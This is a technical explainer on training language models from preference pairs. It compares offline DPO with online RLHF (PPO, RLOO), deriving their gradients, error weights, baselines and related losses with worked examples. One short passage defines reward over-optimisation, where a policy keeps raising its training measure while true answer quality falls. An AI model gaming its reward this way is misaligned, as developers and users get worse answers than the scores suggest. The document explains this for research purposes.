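# Offline preference classification versus online reinforcement learning from human feedback: gradients, sample reuse and stability

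## Preference pairs and the two ways to train on them

Preference training makes a language model more likely to give the answers people prefer. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Each example in the preference data consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Developers use these pairs in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate network to score answers, then has the language model write new answers and reinforces those that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips both steps and trains the language model on the stored pairs with a classification loss, much as one would train a spam filter.

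RLHF became the standard method after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT using the same methods with small changes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a way to solve the same problem without reinforcement learning. Developers have since used DPO or one of its variants to train many well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Researchers still disagree about which differences between the two methods matter.

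### The policy and its starting point

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.09. Long answers have very small probabilities, so in practice people use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the language model is the policy and the whole answer is the action. The probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

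A pretrained model makes a poor starting policy because it continues a prompt instead of answering it. In Lambert's example, such a model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues did this on about 13,000 prompts, with a team of 40 contractors to label the data and write demonstrations. Both methods start from the fine-tuned model and normally keep a frozen copy of it as the reference policy, which developers use to measure how far the trained policy has moved.

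Demonstrations require someone to write a good answer, and they give the model examples to imitate but none to avoid. Comparing two finished answers is often easier than writing one, as Rafailov and colleagues note, and it supplies a bad example along with the good one. A preference pair consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$.

### From choices to scores

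A choice between two answers is a yes-or-no fact, and training needs something graded. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, which this literature calls its reward, and that people pick the higher-scoring answer more often but not always:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

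If the first answer scores one point more than the second, the probability that a labeler picks it is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368 = 0.731$, or about 73 labelers in 100. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of three gives 0.953. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. An answer's score therefore predicts how often people would choose it only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

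Training a reward model means fitting these hidden scores. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and minimise $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over the collected pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.313 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.313 when it scores one point lower.

Human preferences do not entirely fit the Bradley-Terry model, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to cycles in human preferences, which arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, and to annotators who want different things. Standard RLHF and standard DPO both rely on this model, so its faults do not by themselves favour either method.

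### The objective that both methods share

Both methods, at least on paper, look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the answers that the policy $\pi$ generates. The right-hand term, scaled by β, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on answers that were unlikely under the reference.

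A toy case shows the trade. Suppose only two answers exist, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. With β = 1, a policy that always gives the better answer earns a reward of 1 and pays a penalty of 0.693, for a net of 0.307. That is worse than not moving at all, which nets 0.5. The best policy gives the better answer 73.1 per cent of the time, for a net of 0.620. With β = 0.1 the price is so low that the best policy gives the better answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time. (That 0.731 turns up again at β = 1 is no accident. The same link between scores and probabilities is what lets DPO do without a reward model.)

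Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps answers varied when the policy might otherwise collapse to a single high-reward answer. RLHF penalizes drift on the answers it samples, whereas DPO includes β in its loss and does not measure drift. Raheja and Pochhi argue that DPO therefore enforces the constraint only at the optimum, not during training.

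Over-optimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the measure the policy trains on while the true quality of its answers falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define it this way for learned rewards in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and note that the same pattern appears in direct methods that train no reward model.

### One prompt through both pipelines

One sample prompt from the InstructGPT work is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose the fine-tuned model writes two answers. Answer A has five concrete ideas, such as mentoring a junior colleague, while answer B has three vague ones and a pep talk. A labeler picks A. The offline and online pipelines are identical up to this point.

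Under DPO, the pair goes into a fixed dataset, and the training program computes the log-probabilities of A and B under both the policy and the reference policy. The loss uses these four values to compare how much the policy has raised the log-probability of A, relative to the reference, with how much it has raised that of B. The update widens the gap in A's favour. Any further pass over the dataset uses the same two texts, and the policy generates no text during training.

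RLHF uses the pair only to train the reward model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels. In this second stage, the policy receives the prompt alone and writes a new answer, C, which might offer four good ideas and then repeat one. Suppose the reward model scores C at 0.4, when answers to this prompt have averaged 0.9. A reinforcement learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes C less probable. By the time the prompt comes up again, the policy has changed and writes a different answer.

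No human looked at C, so its score is extrapolated from pairs that people did compare, and it may be wrong. DPO trains only on texts that someone compared, but a DPO policy will also produce answers like C once it is in use, and its training loop never samples such answers to check them.

DPO also needs fewer networks in memory than RLHF with PPO. It uses only the policy and the frozen reference. Because the dataset is fixed, a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference network, which according to Lambert cuts peak memory by half. RLHF with PPO holds the policy, the reference, the reward model and often a value network, which predicts from a partly written answer how much reward is still to come. Developers cannot compute the reference log-probabilities in advance because the policy writes the answers during training. This takes time because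 the policy generates an answer one token after another, whereas it can process a stored answer in a single pass.

### Online, offline, on-policy, off-policy

Offline training uses a dataset completed before the run begins, while online training samples and labels new answers during the run. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes methods by whether they collect responses and feedback during training. Separately, an answer is on-policy if the current policy produced it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a person, another model or an older copy of the same policy.

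The terms "online" and "on-policy" usually coincide, but an offline dataset can start on-policy, and online training can become off-policy. In the outline that Rafailov and colleagues give for DPO, the reference policy writes the answers and the trained policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the dataset is on-policy at the first update and drifts off-policy from then on. Other offline datasets were never on-policy. Lambert reports that the developers of both Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen answers from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and their rejected answers from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B. In online training, if the program makes several updates on one batch of fresh answers, only the first update is strictly on-policy.

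In ordinary RLHF, the policy generates new answers throughout training, but the reward model that scores them learned from human comparisons made before the reinforcement stage began. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and training a new reward model, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates the reward model during training. At fixed intervals, such as every few hundred steps, the procedure samples answers from the latest checkpoint, collects new grades from a stronger expert model, and fine-tunes the reward model on them before the policy continues training.

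### Three choices that usually travel together

Standard DPO and standard RLHF differ in three separate ways: the loss, the source of the answers, and whether there is a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi treat the data source as an independent axis in their survey, but their summary table lists DPO as offline and PPO as online. That pairing is customary, but the DPO loss does not require it. The loss needs a chosen and a rejected answer, which can come from any source.

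Researchers have built many of the other combinations. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs generated by the current policy. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* describes three more. RSO (Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization) uses a reward model to help approximate samples from the optimal policy, then trains on pairs of those samples. SPIN uses no reward model and treats the human-approved answer in a fine-tuning dataset as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. RAFT samples several answers, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes on it.

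| Method | Loss | Source of the answers | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise classification | Fixed dataset | No |
| RLHF with PPO | Reinforcement learning | Current policy | Yes |
| Online DPO | Pairwise classification | Current policy | Yes, or another model as judge |
| RSO | Pairwise classification | Approximate samples from the optimal policy | Yes |
| SPIN | Pairwise classification | Fine-tuning dataset (chosen), the model itself (rejected) | No |
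| RAFT | Supervised fine-tuning | Samples from the fine-tuned model | Yes |

If a team compares standard DPO with standard PPO and finds that PPO does better, any of the three differences between them could explain the result. A cleaner experiment would hold two fixed and vary the third. Tang and colleagues partly followed this design in an experiment that *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises. They trained with a single loss, Identity Preference Optimization (a relative of DPO that uses a squared error in place of the logarithm), both on a fixed dataset and on answers that the policy generated during training.

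## The gradient of the offline classification loss

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from the RLHF objective. They solve the objective for its optimal policy, rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry model in place of a reward model's score. The gradient of the resulting loss gives the exact change that one preference pair makes to the model.

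### From the objective to the loss

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. The objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta = \log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference policy in the denominator. The products $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ are all positive but do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum gives a proper distribution:

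$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

We now minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, does not depend on $\pi$, so we only need to minimise the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled.

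We can check this with the earlier toy case, which has two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1. The two products are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so $Z$ is 1.859 and the better answer has probability 1.359/1.859 = 0.731, as before. The logarithm of 1.859 is 0.620, which is also the best policy's net value in that case.

For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ answers of 100 tokens each. DPO avoids the sum. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

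$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the toy case, the recovered reward is log(0.731/0.5) + 0.620 = 0.380 + 0.620 = 1 for the better answer and −0.620 + 0.620 = 0 for the worse one, the same as the original rewards.

Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only log-probabilities, which a program can compute for any stored text. Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for the model's parameters, and fit it by maximum likelihood. The loss on one pair is

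$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]$$

Substituting $\pi_\theta$ for $\pi^*$ is valid even when the policy is only partly trained, because every policy is optimal for some reward. If $r$ is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $\pi_\theta$, with $Z$ equal to 1. This $r$ is the policy's implicit reward, and $m$ is the implicit margin between the two answers. Minimising the DPO loss therefore trains a Bradley-Terry reward model that has no output layer of its own and computes its score from the policy's log-probabilities.

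Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference policy gives every answer nonzero probability, any reward function differs from one of this form only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Adding such an amount changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so using this form doesn't restrict which preferences or optimal policies can be represented. The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two answers under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry.

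Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, extend the result to a family of offline losses. The policy that globally minimises such a loss is also optimal for the KL-regularised objective under the reward function that globally minimises the matching reward-model loss. This result concerns only global minima, which a training run on a finite dataset need not reach, whereas the gradient describes the steps taken during training.

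### The update for one pair

The derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so the derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin depends on the parameters only through the policy's two log-probabilities, because the reference values are constants. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-m)\;\big[s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big], \qquad s(y) = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

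Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, so the update is the learning rate times β, times $\sigma(-m)$, times the chosen answer's score vector minus the rejected answer's. (The appendix of the 2023 paper swaps the two answers inside σ in this derivation and ends with $\sigma(m)$. The formula in its main text is the right one.)

An answer's score vector, $s(y)$, is the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. Adding the chosen answer's score vector and subtracting the rejected answer's widens the margin between them, but it can also make the chosen answer less likely.

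The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the error weight. It equals $1-\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)$ is the probability of the labeler's choice under the implicit reward.

β enters twice, once as a multiplier and once inside σ. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. At a margin of zero, β times the error weight is 0.05 with the smaller value and 0.25 with the larger. Once the log-ratio difference (the bracket in the formula for $m$) has reached 10, the products are 0.027 and 0.003. A larger β thus gives a harder push at the start and cuts it off sooner. In practice the outer β matters less than the formula suggests, because their optimiser, RMSprop, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely removes any constant multiplier.

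This gradient has the same form as the gradient in logistic regression. A logistic classifier with weights $w$ and feature vector $\phi$ predicts label 1 with probability $\sigma(w\cdot\phi)$, and updates $w$ by $(1-\sigma(w\cdot\phi))\,\phi$ when the true label is 1. In DPO, $m$ replaces $w\cdot\phi$, and β times the difference in score vectors replaces $\phi$. The classifier predicts which of two answers the labeler picked. The true label is always 1 because the dataset stores every pair with the chosen answer first.

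The match with a textbook classifier is exact when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from the normalising term. In a neural network, the "features" change during training. The policy's parameters are also used to generate the answers, whereas a spam filter's weights are used only to filter spam.

### Numbers for a correctly labelled pair

The table gives the loss and the error weight for a correctly labeled pair at four margins, with β = 0.1. The log-ratio difference is in nats.

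| Implicit margin $m$ | Log-ratio difference (nats) | Predicted probability of the actual choice, $\sigma(m)$ | Loss | Error weight, $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The pair at −2 gets about 19 times the weight of the pair at 3. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every margin is initially zero and every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5, so the first update does not favour hard pairs over easy ones. A pair can reach a margin of −2 only after updates on other pairs have lowered its margin.

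A difference of 30 nats means that the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about ten trillion since the start. Spread evenly over two answers of 100 tokens each, that is only 0.15 nats per token. Each token of the chosen answer has become about 16 per cent more likely and each token of the rejected one about 14 per cent less likely.

This example uses invented log-probabilities for the career-advice pair from the previous section. The chosen answer, A, is longer than B, so the reference gives A −125 and B −105. After some training, the policy gives A −120 and B −110. The gap between A and B has changed from −20 to −10, so the log-ratio difference is 10, the margin $m$ is 1 and the error weight is 0.269. The pair counts as correctly ranked under DPO because $m$ is positive. The policy still gives B about 22,000 times the probability of A,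 because $m$ only measures how far the policy's gap has moved from the reference's.

### What the weight depends on

The error weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, so each update on a pair pushes its margin up, however large the margin already is and even if the labeler made a mistake. Once the margin $m$ is large, the weight shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$. If the length of the score-vector difference stayed constant, the margin on a single pair would keep growing with the logarithm of the number of updates.

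The same weight also multiplies the gradient of every token in both answers, with a plus sign for the chosen answer and a minus sign for the rejected one, because an answer's score vector is the sum of its token gradients and the weight multiplies the whole sum. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, express many training methods in terms of the coefficient that each token's gradient receives, and DPO's coefficient is constant across each answer. If one of the three ideas in answer B was good, its tokens still get the same negative coefficient as the pep talk. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, see this as a handicap for long reasoning, where DPO penalizes the sound steps in a rejected answer as much as the wrong one.

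Tokens with equal coefficients can affect the update differently. If two answers begin with the same words, the gradients of those shared tokens cancel exactly, because each token follows the same text in both answers. A token that the policy already gives a probability of 0.99 also has a small gradient, whatever its coefficient.

The weight depends only on the policy's margin between the two answers, measured against the reference. It doesn't depend on how much better the chosen answer is, because the label records only which answer won. Suppose the chosen answer is slightly tidier than the rejected one in one pair, while in another the rejected answer is dangerous nonsense. If the policy has the same margin on both pairs, they get the same weight. Wang and colleagues list the same limitation for reward-model training in the standard RLHF pipeline, where all pairs count equally whatever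 the difference in quality.

With repeated labels for each pair, the strength of the preference determines where the margin $m$ settles. If 73 of 100 labelers choose A, the average update is proportional to $0.73\,\sigma(-m) - 0.27\,\sigma(m)$, which simplifies to $0.73-\sigma(m)$ and reaches zero at a margin of about 1. With a single label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

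### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues say their experiments suggest that the error weight is important, because the model can degenerate when trained without it. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. They ran it in their simplest experiment, where the model continues film reviews in a positive tone, but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue experiments because its answers were mostly meaningless.

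An appendix table shows two of its attempts to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a man worries that the woman he is seeing did not answer his texts, and the summary is "girl" followed by "when" repeated over and over. The other post is about accidentally kicking an old woman, and its summary is half a sentence followed by a long string of "when".

The paper attributes this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and the gradient supports that explanation. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an update of constant size can keep lowering that of the rejected answer indefinitely, whatever happens to the rest of the model's output. Under DPO, by contrast, a pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to less than a tenth of its initial value by the time its margin reaches 3.

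However, the unlikelihood baseline is a crude test of the weighting. The reference policy enters DPO's gradient only through $m$, which appears only in the error weight, so removing the weight also removes the reference. The weight also gives badly ranked pairs more influence than well ranked ones and shrinks the update as the margin grows. The baseline lacks both effects, so its failure cannot show which of them kept DPO stable. Two printed samples are also weak evidence of how often or how badly the method fails.

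### The weight in related losses

Other losses keep the same pair of score vectors and change the factor in front. Ideally, training would minimise the number of misranked pairs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) defines risk this way, assigning 0 to a pair with a positive margin and 1 to any other pair. The gradient of this count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent needs a smoother substitute. Tang and colleagues observe that statisticians have developed such substitutes over decades, and that each becomes a preference loss when applied to the implicit margin.

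If the loss is $f(m)$, its gradient is $f'(m)$ times β times the difference in score vectors, and the weight is $-f'(m)$. The table uses the scaling of Tang and colleagues and adds the unweighted update for comparison. Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies all its weights by the same constant, so how the weights vary across a row matters more than their size.

| Loss | $f(m)$ | Weight, $-f'(m)$ | $m=-2$ | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=3$ |
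|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | $-m$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO (logistic) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 below $m=1$, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO (squared) | $(m-1)^2$ | $2(1-m)$ | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | $2\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)^2$ | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.004 |

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) applied it to language models. Its gradient gives each pair a constant weight until the pair's margin reaches the target and zero weight after that, so a slightly wrong pair counts as much as a badly wrong one. SLiC's original form, as Wang and colleagues write it, compares raw log-probabilities without a reference policy and relies on an added supervised fine-tuning term to limit how far the model moves.

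Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses the infinite margin that DPO favours when each pair has a single label. Its squared loss is smallest at a fixed target margin. Beyond that target the gradient weight turns negative, so an update lowers the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, which a DPO update never does. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the squared loss keeps the policy's log-ratios near those of the reference, while minimising the DPO loss does not. IPO also treats preference learning as regression, whereas DPO treats it as classification. For log-linear policies, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) reduces IPO to ordinary linear regression, which has a closed-form solution.

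Papers scale IPO differently. Raheja and Pochhi, like Tang and colleagues, set the target margin to 1, while *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) set it to one half. Doubling β converts one into the other. With a target of one half and β = 0.1, the target log-ratio difference is just 5 nats for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* points out that using the same target for every pair strengthens the signal on pairs whose answers are nearly equal in quality and weakens it on pairs where one answer is far better.

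A target of 5 nats can also be too small to reverse the model's ranking of two answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference favours the rejected answer by more than the target, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. The career-advice pair, with its 20-nat gap, would be an example.

Unlike the other losses, the Savage loss has a weight that falls for pairs that the policy ranks very badly. Because the weight rises and then falls, the loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses. They note that it has proved robust to outliers in other settings. DPO puts the most weight on badly misranked pairs, whether they are hard examples or labeling errors.

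Tang and colleagues trained policies with several losses from the family, in a controlled experiment and on summarisation. Despite the losses' different shapes, they found similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference once they had tuned β for each loss. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* relies on this finding when it treats conclusions about IPO as partly transferable to other losses. A hinge loss gives equal weight to all errors below its target, so if it can match DPO after tuning, the unlikelihood baseline's unweighted update probably failed because nothing stopped it.

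## The gradient of online reinforcement learning, and the two compared

DPO computes its gradient from a pair of answers and a label marking the preferred one. Online reinforcement learning updates the policy using answers the policy has just written, with a reward for each instead of a label. With two answers per prompt, this update reduces to the same difference of score vectors as in DPO, multiplied by a different coefficient.

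### The policy gradient

Take one prompt and leave the KL penalty aside for a moment. The average reward of the policy's answers is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The program cannot differentiate the score through the text, because text is discrete and the scorer is a separate program. It doesn't need to. The reward of a given answer does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change when the parameters do. Since $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, each $\nabla\pi$ in the sum equals $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which gives

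$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The policy gradient is the score vector times the reward, averaged over the policy's own answers. A program can estimate this average by sampling a few answers. Williams published the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992.

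The formula uses the reward only as a number, so the reward can come from any scorer. In *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) give unit tests for generated code as an example, and point out that DPO and similar methods cannot optimise an arbitrary reward.

The KL penalty fits into the same formula. Replace the reward with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

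The average of the penalised reward $R$ over the policy's answers is the objective that RLHF and DPO share. Unlike $r$, $R$ depends on θ, so the product rule adds a second term to the gradient, $-\beta$ times the average score vector. That average is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, which is also why subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

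### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the mean unchanged

Adding 100 to every Bradley-Terry score leaves the average policy update unchanged but makes individual updates very noisy, even though only the gaps between scores matter.

Suppose there are two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of the better answer. The score vectors are single numbers, 0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse one. Sampling the better answer gives an update of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and sampling the worse one gives 0, so the average is 0.25. With rewards of 101 and 100, the two possible updates are 50.5 and −50. The average is still 0.25, but a program that updates on one sample at a time takes large steps in opposite directions, with a standard deviation of about 50.

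Subtracting the average reward, 100.5, before multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the better answer and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for the worse one, so every sample yields the exact gradient. Real policies have many possible answers and many parameters, so a baseline reduces the noise in their gradients but does not remove it.

The subtraction is harmless because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

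Multiplying this average by any number $b$ still gives zero, so $r - b$ and $r$ give the same mean update. This requires that the baseline $b$ not depend on the particular answer it is subtracted from, and that the answers come from the current policy. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage.

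### PPO: a value network, per-token advantages and clipping

PPO learns its baseline with the value network, also called the critic. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the advantage as the difference between a Q-value and a V-value. The critic predicts the V-value, which is the expected return at a given point in the text. The Q-value is the expected return once the policy has chosen a particular next token. PPO can therefore give each token its own advantage.

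It estimates these by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Write $V_t$ for the critic's prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for any reward that arrives at that token. In language-model training the reward model's score arrives only at the end, though the KL penalty can add a small charge at every token. With no discounting of later rewards, which is common for text,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

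$\delta_t$ is how much the expected reward rose when the policy wrote token $t$. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly later changes count towards earlier tokens.

Answer C from the career-advice example has four good ideas, then repeats one, and scores 0.4 where answers to the prompt have averaged 0.9. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 at the start, 1.1 after the four ideas and 0.5 after the repetition. Treating each stretch of text as one step, and leaving out the KL penalty:

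| Stretch of answer C | Prediction before | Prediction or score after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four good ideas | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| The repeated idea | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| End of the answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With λ = 0, the update correctly makes the good ideas more likely and the repetition less likely, but only if the critic's predictions are right. A wrong prediction pushes the policy in the wrong direction. With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors no longer bias the update, but the update penalises the good ideas for everything that came after them. Intermediate values are a compromise between these two faults. At λ = 0.95, a change 20 tokens later counts at 36 per cent of its size, and a change 100 tokens later at under 1 per cent.

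PPO also makes several updates on one batch of answers. After the first, the policy that is learning no longer matches the older copy that wrote the answers, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's new probability to its old one. It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

averaged over tokens. At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with advantages in place of rewards. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.30. If its advantage is positive, PPO pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.36, after which the gradient for that token is zero. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.24. The minimum makes the cut-off one-sided: when other updates have carried a bad token up to 0.40, the gradient stays on and brings it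 back down.

Clipping tends to limit how far a batch can move the policy, but it doesn't guarantee a bound. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) object in *REBEL* that it can remove the gradient from individual samples without keeping the policy as a whole close to the previous one. It also applies the same fixed range to every sample, and clipped samples no longer contribute to the update. Gao and colleagues find it odd that developers adopted an algorithm designed to train two-layer networks from scratch for continuous control, since a randomly initialised network needs protection from large updates more than a pretrained language model does.

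### RLOO and GRPO: other answers as the baseline

A program that samples several answers to the same prompt can do without a critic. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one. In the form that *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives, with $k$ sampled answers and the KL penalty inside each $R_i$, the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

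Suppose answer C has a penalised reward of 0.4, and the other three answers in its group have 0.9, 1.3 and 1.0. Those three average 1.07, so C's advantage is −0.67. The program samples the answers independently, so the baseline for C doesn't depend on C and the gradient estimate is unbiased. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applied RLOO to language models, likens the baseline to a parameter-free value function that the program rebuilds at every step. Sampling several answers takes extra time. The method also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the update pushes down the probability of C's good ideas along with its repetition.

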